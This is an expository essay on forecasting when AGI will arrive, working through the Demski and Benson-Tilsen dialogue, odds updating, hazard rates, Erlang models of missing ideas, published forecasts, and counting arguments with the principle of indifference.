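# How well priors, counting arguments and evidence support short AI timelines

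## What is in dispute when people argue over short AI timelines?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, although many forecasters use a higher or lower threshold. A timeline is short if it puts a large share of its probability within about ten years. People who work on the risks of AI plan around these forecasts, because a project that needs twenty years to produce results seems pointless to someone who expects AGI in five.

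In July 2025 Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published a dialogue titled *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Both think advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and both want AGI research to stop. Demski put the chance of AGI by about 2030 at 60% and 50% at different points in the dialogue, and had lowered it to about 30% by the end. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen put his own estimate at around 1% or 0.5%.

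Demski and Benson-Tilsen had seen the same AI systems and agreed about many of their flaws. Demski described a large language model that explained category theory to him like an interactive textbook, then made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way. He accepted that such models do badly on novel tasks and need far more data than people do, but he expected larger models and better training to fix these problems. Benson-Tilsen saw no good evidence that researchers already had the ideas a general intelligence needs.

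### Medians and milestones

Forecasters often summarize a timeline by its median, the year by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. Some medians come directly from a model. For others, the forecaster adjusts the model's output to account for whatever the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, calls these "all-things-considered" forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

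A median doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. In August 2026, three members of that group published all-things-considered distributions for the arrival of an "automated coder" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Eli Lifland gave 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Their 10% dates are five months apart, but their 90% dates are about forty years apart. Both forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

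An automated coder is not necessarily AGI, and the choice of milestone can change the forecast date by years. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

Demski and Benson-Tilsen never agreed on what "AGI" means. Demski wanted to apply it to the language models of 2025, because they are much more general than a chess program, and to keep "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for systems that can do almost anything better than humans can. Benson-Tilsen objected that whether current systems are generally intelligent was half of what they were arguing about. On Demski's usage, AGI had already arrived, and his figures of 60%, 50% and 30% are for something more demanding than human-level intellectual work. In his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce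 existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen used AGI for something that transforms the world the way humanity did, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to make powerful artefacts. A narrow program that discovered how to manufacture things atom by atom would not count, though it might be just as dangerous.

The AI Futures Project has moved towards milestones that describe what a company would do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also forecast a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. This second milestone is closest to AGI as most people understand it, and arguably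 goes beyond it.

Looser phrases need to be defined before anyone can check predictions that use them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has predicted "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spells this out as AI that can, among other things, advance AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as it would go with human labour. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on that list, asks how anyone can score the prediction a year later.

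Forecasters can agree on a definition and still disagree about timelines. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, three forecasters estimated when 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely would be automated. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40. Part of the difference, according to Erdil, was that the other two forecast AGI mainly from the growth of computing power. He gave a leading model of that kind a 50% chance of capturing most of what matters. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

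### Priors, evidence and odds

Erdil's answer is about what to believe when the evidence runs out, and probability theory has a standard way of keeping that apart from the evidence itself. A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The *prior* is the credence before the person takes a given body of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the credence afterwards. The link between them is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. In odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

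posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence that AGI will come soon, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then see evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is coming soon as if it is not. Updating correctly triples the odds to 3 to 9, which is a credence of 25%. The same correct update would take a person who started at 1% to only about 3%, and a person who started at 50% to 75%.

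The same arithmetic shows how far apart Demski and Benson-Tilsen were. Demski's final 30% is odds of 3 to 7 and Benson-Tilsen's 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so they differ by a factor of about 42. With 0.5% in place of 1% the factor is about 85, and between Demski's original 60% and 0.5% it is nearly 300. The 42-fold gap could come entirely from their priors, entirely from how strongly they think the evidence favours "soon", or from both. If it were split evenly, they would differ by a factor of six or seven on each, and neither man need look unreasonable on either.

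The dialogue suggests that the dispute is partly about priors and partly about evidence. When Demski asked where the belief in some big unsolved problem came from, Benson-Tilsen answered, "Fundamentally it's priors." But he also discounted the evidence, arguing that the impressive behaviour of language models had turned out to need less general intelligence than people used to think, and so supports short timelines less than it seems to. Demski replied that he could talk to his computer as he would to a person, and that perhaps both of them would call this strong evidence without that discount.

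"Not soon" covers many different scenarios. Good performance on coding tasks, for example, is fairly unsurprising if AGI is twelve years away and needs one more idea, but rather more surprising if machines can do almost nothing without a complete theory of intelligence. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how a person spreads credence over the long timelines, which again depends partly on priors.

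### High credence and good support

The word "confident" caused confusion in the comments under the dialogue. One reader reserved "high confidence" for probabilities above 75%, and Demski pointed out that none of his three figures would then qualify. He added that a credence is too high or too low only relative to some baseline. For example, 1% is high to someone who strongly believes the right number is 0.001%. The reader decided that "high credence" was the better term and gave the example of someone who buys a lottery ticket with inside knowledge that the winning number is one of three. The buyer's one-in-three chance is far higher than other players' chances, but the buyer would still not be confident of winning.

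A credence can be low but well supported, or higher but poorly supported. The ticket buyer's 33% is low in everyday terms, but it rests on excellent information. In 2016, Demski privately gave 50% to the idea that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, could be the right approach for AGI, because he could not decide beyond a coin flip. He also admitted that for several years his timelines had depended on whom he had talked to last. Those estimates had little support, since his median for superintelligence was decades away after a conversation with Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after one with Kokotajlo.

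Benson-Tilsen raised this point against Demski's 60%. He would have disagreed with 15% too, but would have found it less strange. He thought Demski would need to have seen something specific to give better than even odds within five years. That seems fair, but it seems equally fair to ask what supports 0.5%, or odds of 199 to 1 against. Benson-Tilsen answers that an uninformed person should spread the probability over a long period, which leaves little for any five years.

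### Chances per year

The *hazard rate*, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, shows most clearly how a forecaster spreads probability over time. At a constant 10% a year, the chance of five years without AGI is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that it arrives within five years. Adding 10% five times would give 50%, which is too high because the later years matter only if the earlier ones passed without AGI. A 60% chance within five years requires a constant hazard rate of about 17% a year, a 30% chance requires about 7%, and a 1% chance requires about 0.2%.

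The yearly chance of AGI need not stay constant. Benson-Tilsen asked Demski whether he gave every year the same 10% chance or expected the chance to drop if five years went by without AGI. Demski expected a drop. He said that spending on computing clusters had been growing exponentially and could not keep doing so beyond 2030 without something quite extreme happening. If that spending had produced nothing dramatic by then, he added, that would be some evidence against deep learning.

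The difference matters even to people who agree about the next five years. If the annual probability is 10% for five years and 2% after that, the cumulative probability at five years is 41%, the same as with a constant 10%. At ten years it is 47% instead of 65%, and the median is about thirteen years away instead of under seven.

By contrast, Benson-Tilsen's hazard rate rises over time. His 2023 essay gave rough guesses of 3 to 10% for the first ten to fifteen years and 40 to 45% for the following 45 or so, with a median around 2075. The midpoints of these ranges imply a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year at first and about 1.3% a year later. He gave the later years more probability because he thought some ideas were still missing and did not know how many.

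### Forecasts as of November 2026

Group forecasts vary about as much as the two debaters' views. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the survey gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2040, while other accounts give 2047.

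| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, as TechBullion reports | Early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None reported |
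| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, as Lee reports | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth professionals in non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2040 or 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

Removing the conditions from these forecasts makes early dates less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is nearer 40% (half of 80%), and the median date is later. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody slows down. Someone who gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and a 30% chance of a slowdown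 that would delay it past that year, should give 42% overall (70% of 60%).

The age of a forecast matters too. AI Impacts' respondents answered before September 2024, when the first "reasoning models", which companies train to work through problems step by step, appeared. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed within months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November all of the forecasters thought one likely in 2027. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

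Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress over the previous eighteen months than actually occurred, superforecasters most of all. That is a reason not to favor the panel over the AI Futures Project just because the panel seems more sober, and to examine the grounds for each forecast instead.

People base their timelines on several kinds of grounds. Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence is probably a long way off because nobody knows how to build it. Others count the ways the future could go and ask in how many of them AGI comes soon, or use the time past research efforts took as a base rate. Some appeal to simplicity, arguing that a trend that continues needs less explanation than one that breaks. Some forecasters average many models or multiply the probabilities of a chain of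 steps. Nearly all of these people also cite the progress of AI systems since about 2020, which supports short timelines only to the extent that it would have been surprising if AGI were still decades away.

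## Does it follow from our ignorance of how minds work that AGI is far off?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues for long timelines mainly from what people don't know about intelligence. Partway through the 2025 dialogue he summarized the argument in five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A priori, a piece of silicon does not implement those ideas, just as a pile of steel does not happen to be a bridge. So AGI is probably a rather long way off.
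3. There is no strong body of evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. People should therefore take a fairly uninformed view, leaning somewhat towards shorter timelines.
5. An uninformed view spreads its probability over a long period, so timelines are long.

"A priori" here means before looking at how AI research is going. Demski agreed that AGI needs several ideas and that computer hardware doesn't supply them. But he thought the ideas were much easier to find than Benson-Tilsen did, and he denied that the first two points imply that AGI is far off. He also thought existing AI systems were better evidence than Benson-Tilsen allowed.

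### Why AGI might need several more ideas

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen calls his position the "conceptual AGI" view. He expects people to make the first AGI by combining ideas about intelligence as significant as search, universal computation or gradient descent (adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its errors). He thinks such ideas depend on a few exceptional thinkers, and that some ideas can only come after others. He also claims, less strongly, that humanity doesn't have enough of these ideas yet.

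Benson-Tilsen's main reason for thinking that minds need many ideas is how evolution produced minds. Natural selection acts on whole lives, so a genetic change that subtly alters the brain can spread even if its benefit appears only after twenty years. AI training mostly rewards success on short tasks with clear scores, and researchers usually test ideas on small training runs before paying for big ones. He therefore expects AI research to find the ideas that help quickly and to miss many that matter over months or years. He still expects people to reach AGI about a million times faster than evolution did.

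Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the growth of computing power, suggested that with enough of it, people could get around the missing ideas by running an artificial evolution until it found AGI. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that this would work eventually. But he thinks most attempts would produce almost nothing, and that designing a simulated world in which interesting things do evolve would take new ideas. Evolution also needs many generations in sequence, which extra computers can't easily speed up.

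Demski doubted that progress in AI still depends on deep insights that come once a century, because so much progress had come from making existing systems larger. He also thought that the choice of method had mattered less than people assume, and that genetic algorithms do about as well as deep learning when given as much ingenuity and processing power. Many old ideas may never have been properly tested. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take graduate students thirty years to implement. If AI tools cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try all the untested designs and learn from the results much faster.

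None of this settles how many ideas are missing. Evolution produced minds through a very long search, but that doesn't show that such a search was necessary. Demski's examples show that AI has improved without many deep new ideas, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that this kind of improvement leads to general intelligence.

### Were bridges a long way off?

Demski mainly objected to inferring from missing ideas that AGI is far off. He asked whether the same reasoning would show that bridges, too, are a priori a long way off. Piles of steel do not turn into bridges by themselves, but people who want to cross rivers build bridges quite often. He thought this inference was "a very loose and unreliable form of argument".

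A commenter defended the inference by pointing out that bridges were a long way off at most times when there weren't any. Demski replied that this depends on what counts as a bridge, because simple ones are easy to make and useful almost everywhere. According to Infoplease's *bridge, structure*, the earliest were logs across streams, or pairs of ropes or vines. People who had trees and streams were presumably never far from building one of these. Arched bridges of stone or brick came much later, and their oldest traces, in the eastern Mediterranean, date from between 4000 and 2000 BC.

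The commenter was right about arches. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so at a randomly chosen moment before the first arched bridge, the chance that it was less than a century away was about 1 in 3,000. But the same arithmetic works for anything that took a long time to arrive, and people can't use it to determine whether they are living near the end of the wait. A mason who had already built arched doorways had good reason to expect an arched bridge sooner than those odds suggest.

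Demski's deeper worry was about what "a priori" includes. If it means knowing only the laws of physics, almost everything in a modern city is extremely improbable, and predicting the modern world requires taking account of many more facts. These include that intelligent beings live on the planet, that they had an industrial revolution a few centuries ago and a computing revolution a few decades ago, and that some of them are trying hard to build AGI. Demski didn't think there was one correct place to draw the line between the prior and the evidence, but he worried that by moving it, a person could leave some of these facts out of both.

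A fact can be treated as part of the prior or as evidence, as long as it counts exactly once. Suppose someone knows only that a planet has a technological civilization, and gives odds of 1 to 999 that AGI arrives there in a particular five-year period. Learning that thousands of skilled people are spending enormous sums on building it might multiply the odds by 50, and seeing what language models can do might multiply them by another 4. That makes 200 to 999, or 17%. Someone who includes the people and the money in the prior would start at about 5% and also end at 17%. But someone who starts from 1 to 999 and updates only on the language models would end at 0.4%. The opposite mistake, counting the people and the money twice, is just as bad and gives 91%.

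Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never meant a world without minds. He meant that even a mind with understanding and purpose can't get a bridge by throwing beams together, because it needs to know about loads and steel. Demski still thought the comparison was slightly unfair, since people who have already gathered the steel beams will probably manage to build the bridge, but he agreed that builders without trigonometry would have some trouble.

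He compared the AGI he expected to a heap of beams piled high enough to stick out of the water, which a car could drive across with no guarantee of safety. Benson-Tilsen said the heap would collapse under the first truck. He guessed that AI researchers were more like people trying to build a bridge without even an intuitive understanding of gravity.

By the end, Benson-Tilsen accepted that people trying to build bridges make bridges vastly more likely, and more likely to come soon. He still thought that predicting a date within a few years requires knowing what the first bridge would take and how much of that remains unsolved, and he would want to see a proof of concept for the core elements. That standard seems right for someone who says AGI will arrive in 2029. Demski may not need to meet it, because his final estimate was 30%, which leaves 70% for later dates or never.

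### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

People often tell Benson-Tilsen that the obstacles between AI systems and AGI are gone, so AGI could come at any time. He calls this the "no blockers" intuition in his 2023 essay. He answers that bridges don't hold weight just because nothing prevents them from doing so, and that somebody has to work out how to make them hold it.

Kokotajlo objected that things that grow often succeed unless something stops them. He gave the example of animal breeding, which works even though breeders understood almost nothing about what went on inside the animals. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among genomes that evolution has already made very good, and that AI researchers have nothing comparable to choose from. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers could mix and mutate digital copies of human brains.

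But language models start from a large share of everything people have written. In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen agreed that it would be a crux if this text contained the core methods of human thought in a form a model could learn. He doubted that it did, because writers publish their results and leave out the false starts and small habits of mind that led to them. Demski expected models to pick up enough of those habits anyway, particularly as companies train them to reason at length. This disagreement seems more important than the bridge analogy because it concerns whether AI research is more like breeding than like building from nothing.

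A second version of the intuition is that so many people are trying to make AGI that someone will succeed unless there is a strong obstacle. Benson-Tilsen rightly calls it an accounting mistake to conclude from this that no more understanding is needed, because the argument relies on someone else supplying that understanding. But a short timeline requires only that someone finds the remaining ideas in time, and the number of people looking for them is clearly relevant to whether that happens.

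"We just need X" is a similar intuition, where X might be memory, self-play, continual learning (learning that goes on after a system is in use), or AI systems that do AI research. Someone who thinks only X is missing may believe AGI is close as soon as a paper presents a version of X, but that version may have little of the power they had in mind. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of self-play. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, and self-play of a sort also helped produce human intelligence. But he thinks the kind found in evolution, or among children, is much richer than a program playing a board game against a copy of itself.

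He made the same complaint in the comments under the dialogue, when readers proposed that language models mainly lacked continual learning and long-term memory. He replied that seeing no other obstacle is not a reason to think there is none. This is a good objection to anyone confident that one more idea will be enough, but it isn't a reason to think that five more are needed. In the essay, Benson-Tilsen said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take.

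### From an uninformed view to a number

If nobody knows how many ideas are missing, Benson-Tilsen concludes, probability should be spread over a long period. But spreading it evenly over the next hundred years puts 5% in the next five, five to ten times his own estimate of 1% or 0.5%. To get down to 1%, it would have to be spread evenly over five hundred years. His estimate must therefore rest on more than ignorance about the date, probably on his belief that several ideas are missing and that each takes a long time to find.

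He suggested a way to model this in the 2023 essay: a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the total waiting time for a fixed number of events that happen one after another, when each event has a constant chance per unit of time. If *k* ideas are missing and each takes *m* years on average, the chance of finding all of them within *t* years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/m) × [1 + (t/m) + (t/m)²/2! + … + (t/m)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

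If each idea takes ten years on average, t/m is 0.5 for a five-year period. If one idea is missing, the bracket is 1 and the chance is 1 − 0.607, or 39%. If two are missing, the bracket is 1.5 and the chance is 9%. If three are missing, the chance is 1.4%.

A mixture averages these answers, weighted by how likely each number of missing ideas seems. Equal weight on one, two and three missing ideas gives a 17% chance within five years, while equal weight on every number from one to ten gives 5%. The chance falls without any new evidence, because the added numbers contribute almost nothing to it and take weight away from the case of one missing idea. For any list that runs from one to at least three, the result is very close to 50% divided by the length of the list, so it would take a list of about fifty to reach Benson-Tilsen's 1%.

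The time each idea takes matters just as much. Benson-Tilsen thinks that most researchers never have an idea of the relevant kind, that a lucky one has a single such idea in a lifetime, and that only an exceptional genius has several. Demski counted changes in how companies train language models. He named training on human ratings in 2022 and training on problems with checkable answers in 2024, which makes about one every two years. The chance of finding every missing idea within five years looks very different at these rates:

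| Missing ideas | 30 years per idea | 10 years per idea | 2 years per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 39% | 92% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 9% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 1.4% | 46% |
| Equal weight on 1 to 3 | 6% | 17% | 70% |
| Equal weight on 1 to 10 | 1.7% | 5% | 25% |

Demski reached his final 30% by roughly this kind of reasoning. He thought an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI at a runaway pace) could happen before 2030 if one or two more training shifts were enough to produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation, or if companies got there by scaling alone before the money for it ran out around 2028. At one shift every two years, one or two shifts within five years are quite likely, but he doubted whether they would be enough.

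But the two men are probably not counting the same things. A new training method might be a fifth of a Benson-Tilsen idea, or no part of one. How the work is divided also affects the forecast, even when the expected total stays the same. One idea that takes ten years on average has a 39% chance of arriving within five years. Five steps that take two years each on average have the same expected total, but only an 11% chance of all arriving within five years, because delays and lucky breaks partly cancel out over several steps. Dividing the problem into more steps therefore narrows the forecast, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the date. Someone certain that exactly ten ideas remained, each taking ten years on average, would be making a very confident forecast, with less than one chance in a billion of AGI in the next five years.

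We can avoid choosing where the list ends by asking how likely it is that the next idea found will be the last one needed. If that chance is always 50% and ideas take ten years each, the chance of AGI within five years is 22%. At the same pace, Benson-Tilsen's forecast of 1% corresponds to a 2% chance that the next idea is the last, and Demski's 30% to a 71% chance. If ideas come every two years, those chances fall to 0.4% and 14%. I think they show the disagreement more clearly than the forecasts do. At Demski's faster pace, he can be fairly doubtful that any particular advance will be the last one needed and still arrive at 30%.

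Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades, guessed in a TED talk that reaching it would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. One can turn this range into a probability by treating zero, one and two as equally likely and assuming that each breakthrough takes ten years on average. If no breakthrough is needed, assume also that scaling alone is certain to produce superintelligence within five years. The overall chance of superintelligence within five years is then 49%, and two-thirds of that figure comes from the zero case. If zero is excluded and one and two are equally likely, the chance is 24%. Yudkowsky gave only a range, so none of these numbers is his forecast. But they show how much the estimate depends on including the possibility that no breakthrough is needed,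 which is unlikely on Benson-Tilsen's view and a live possibility on Demski's.

### The whack-a-mole exchange

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live debate between the two men, argued that the list of missing ideas is probably longer than it looks. He borrowed the argument from disputes about AI safety, in which a pessimist names a danger, an optimist suggests a fix, and the pessimist names another danger. After enough rounds, the optimist should expect dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Bagiński saw the same pattern when Benson-Tilsen kept pointing out flaws in language models and Demski kept suggesting repairs.

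Demski replied that safety researchers may lose everything the first time they miss a problem, while researchers trying to make AI more capable can try again after a failure, so they don't need a theory that covers every obstacle in advance. He added that they don't need to overcome every obstacle themselves. If AI systems become good enough at the skills that AI research requires, those systems could take over the work while still being worse than people at other things.

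Bagiński didn't think the number of retries was relevant. He had in mind a common cause that would keep producing new flaws however many the researchers fixed. With unlimited time, they might remove that cause by fixing one flaw after another, but the dialogue was about whether superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. I think this is a good reply, because unlimited attempts can make success nearly certain in the long run without making it likely in five years.

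Demski's better argument is that each improvement in AI makes the next one easier to find, so researchers might fill the gaps in AI quickly even if nobody understands where those gaps come from until very late. Suppose the first missing idea takes ten years on average and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then even an endless series of ideas would take only twenty years on average, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 20. If each idea instead takes 90% as long as the last, the average total is a hundred years.

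The effect on the next five years is smaller, because the first idea still has to come at the old speed. With three ideas missing, halving the wait after each idea raises the five-year chance from 1.4% to about 7%. Benson-Tilsen doubts that even this much acceleration is likely. He accepts that automating the laborious parts of research would speed up the search for AGI, but probably not by much more than a factor of two, since ten times as much free time doesn't produce ten times as many deep ideas. He also thinks AI companies mostly aren't looking for the ideas that matter, so working faster would help them little.

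Bagiński found Demski's picture somewhat compelling but still rather unlikely, and he would prefer that nobody test it. Demski can't show that the players will get stronger fast enough, and Bagiński can't show that there is a common cause. A long history of fixes that uncover new flaws is some reason to expect more flaws, but a series of successful repairs would look the same while it was still under way.

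### Should the chance of AGI drop after 2030?

In the Erlang model, the yearly chance of AGI, given that it has not yet arrived, stays level or rises. If one idea is missing and takes ten years on average to find, that chance is about 10% every year. If two such ideas are missing, it starts close to zero because someone has to find both, reaches about 5% after ten years, and then climbs slowly towards 10%. With equal weight on one, two and three missing ideas, it starts at about 3.3% and reaches 4.5% after ten years. Demski expects nearly the reverse, with a high yearly chance until about 2030 and a much lower one afterwards.

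Shulman gave the usual reason to think that the chance per year of reaching AGI is temporarily high. As Benson-Tilsen reports the argument, spending on computation for machine learning has been rising several times faster than it did for most of AI's history. If AGI needs some unknown amount of computation, the world is passing through the possible amounts unusually fast, so the chance of reaching the needed amount in any given year is unusually high. Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but says that it works only if people are increasing all the necessary inputs. They aren't producing many more great thinkers about the nature of intelligence, and many new AI researchers work on variations of existing ideas.

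Demski drew on an estimate by Vladimir Nesov, who analyses the growth of AI computing, that the computation behind the leading training systems was increasing by about 3.55 times a year. At that rate, it would grow more than 500-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2030. He saw cost, electricity and the time needed to build the computers as the limits on this growth. If growth fell to 40% a year once companies reached those limits, and every tenfold increase in computation was equally likely to be the one that produces AGI, the yearly chance of AGI would fall to about a quarter of what it was.

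Demski relied on more than computation. If only the size of training runs changed by July 2030, he would put the chance of superintelligence by then at no more than 10%. But he thought money and talent would dry up at about the same time as the growth in computation.

Benson-Tilsen asked, "Why no smear?" He couldn't see why AGI should need either one more increase in computing power or several decades, with so little probability that it needs a little, a fair amount, or a lot more work on the algorithms. Later, in the comments, he accepted that the chance of AGI might be high now and decline later, but he didn't see why it would drop so sharply. A new resource may take longer than expected to reach the right projects, and an insight may take years to implement and then lead to smaller insights. He would expect a distribution with two separate peaks only from someone who had a very specific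 method in mind and thought that nothing similar would work if it failed.

Demski's other reason for a drop was that years without dramatic results would be evidence against deep learning. Benson-Tilsen seems right that this decline should be gradual. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a world in which the current approach works, with a 20% chance of AGI each year, and a world in which it doesn't, with a 1% chance. The combined chance starts at 10.5% a year. After five years without AGI, credence in the first world has fallen to about 26%, and the yearly chance to 5.9%. After ten years, the yearly chance is 3%.

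The limit on spending could produce a steeper drop, and Demski told Benson-Tilsen that this was where the sudden cutoff came from. But he isn't certain when it will happen. He thought growth might already struggle after 2028, and that investors might lose their nerve even sooner. Suppose the yearly chance is 10% before the slowdown and 2.5% after it, and that the slowdown is equally likely to begin in each year from 2028 to 2032. Then the expected chance is 10% in 2027, 8.5% in 2028, 7% in 2029, and so on down to 2.5% in 2032. (This leaves out a small correction, since a year without AGI is itself slight evidence that the slowdown has already begun.)

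Uncertainty about timing therefore turns Demski's cliff into a gradual decline, but the yearly chance still falls to a quarter of its earlier level. To deny that it falls so far, Benson-Tilsen needs his separate claim that deep ideas are the main bottleneck. If they are, the present growth in computing power isn't raising the yearly chance by much, so the chance won't fall much when that growth ends.

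## Can counting possibilities tell us when AGI will arrive?

Giving equal weight to every possible number of missing ideas was a small *counting argument*, which is an argument that an outcome is probable because many of the listed possibilities lead to it, or improbable because few do. The May 2026 post *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form. If someone draws from a space that holds many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, they will probably get an X.

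People on both sides of the debate about timelines count possibilities in this way. Some argue that AGI must be very hard to find because almost no possible computer program is a mind. Others argue that AGI must be near because AI could stop improving at any of a great many levels, so it would be a coincidence if it stopped at ours. Still others argue that AGI must be far off because civilization may last for millions of years, so it would be a coincidence if AGI came in this particular decade. These arguments have the same form but reach conflicting conclusions.

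### The principle of indifference

Counting arguments usually rely on the principle of indifference. *How to be indifferent*, a paper forthcoming in *Noûs*, defines this as a requirement to spread credence evenly over a set of possibilities when the evidence supports none of them more than any other. The principle correctly gives each face of a die one chance in six. But people design dice to land evenly, as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the AI Optimists blog. The principle's success with dice is therefore poor evidence that it works for things nobody designed that way.

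The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a well-known example of how the rule goes wrong. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and an outsider who knows nothing else about them has to estimate the chance that the next cube has sides of half a metre or less. Equal weight on every length gives 50%. But the faces of such a cube have an area of at most a quarter of a square metre, out of a possible one square metre, so equal weight on every area gives 25%. Equal weight on every volume gives 12.5%.

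The probability that AGI arrives by a given date depends on how the possibilities are listed. Suppose someone knows only that AGI will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. If they give every date equal weight, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 9%. They could instead give equal weight to every average speed of research, from covering a hundredth of the distance to AGI each year to covering all of it in one year. AGI arrives within ten years if researchers cover at least a tenth of the distance each year, so the chance is now 91%. If they give the range from 1 to 10 years as much weight as the range from 10 to 100, the chance is 50%.

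### Defences of the principle

Roger White, a philosopher who defends the principle, argues that the evidence about the cubes can't be even in all these ways at once. Suppose it supports short sides as much as long ones, and also supports every quarter of the range of areas equally. The cubes with short sides are the ones in the lowest quarter of areas, so the evidence would support that quarter as much as the other three together, and also as much as any one of them. Each upper quarter would then have as much support as all three combined, which is absurd. So White thinks the principle never applied to both lists.

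Novack (2010), in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, accepts the principle but thinks White's defence of it relies on false premises. He holds that the evidence in these examples is symmetrical, and that the contradiction comes from other assumptions. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, argues that White's defence fails, as part of a dispute over whether two people with the same evidence can reasonably start from different priors. If they can, a forecaster who says 9% and another who says 50% may both be reasonable. Even if White is right, his argument doesn't settle which list the person outside the factory should use.

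According to Belrose and Pope, another philosopher, Michael Huemer, would choose between variables by applying the principle only to those that explain the others. If a machine cuts each cube to a set length, the length explains the area, so he would count possible lengths. Belrose and Pope don't accept this rule, but it seems helpful for timelines. AGI's arrival date depends on how many ideas are missing, how fast people find them and how long the money lasts. Under Huemer's rule, a forecaster should assign probabilities to those factors first, then use them to calculate the probabilities of different arrival dates.

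Equal weights can also stop a person from learning. White has tried to use indifference to justify induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. *Fool Me Once* (2017) replies that in his main test cases, indifference makes induction no more accurate than random guessing. For example, eleven coin tosses can come out in 2,048 ways. If all are equally likely, only two remain possible after ten heads, and the chance of another head is still 50%. Giving equal weight to every possible bias of the coin would instead make it 92%. Similarly, someone who gave equal weight to every conceivable history of AI could watch decades of steady progress and learn nothing from it about the next year.

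### Almost no program is a mind

There are 2^1,000,000 possible programs of a million bits. Even if 2^900,000 of them were minds, someone picking programs at random would need about 2^100,000 attempts to find one, so nobody would ever build AGI this way.

But researchers don't pick programs at random. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares this count to the creationist argument that evolution is impossible because a working protein would form by chance only once in 10^77 or 10^150 attempts. Mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the useful ones. Working proteins also tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so evolution could turn one into the other without starting again.

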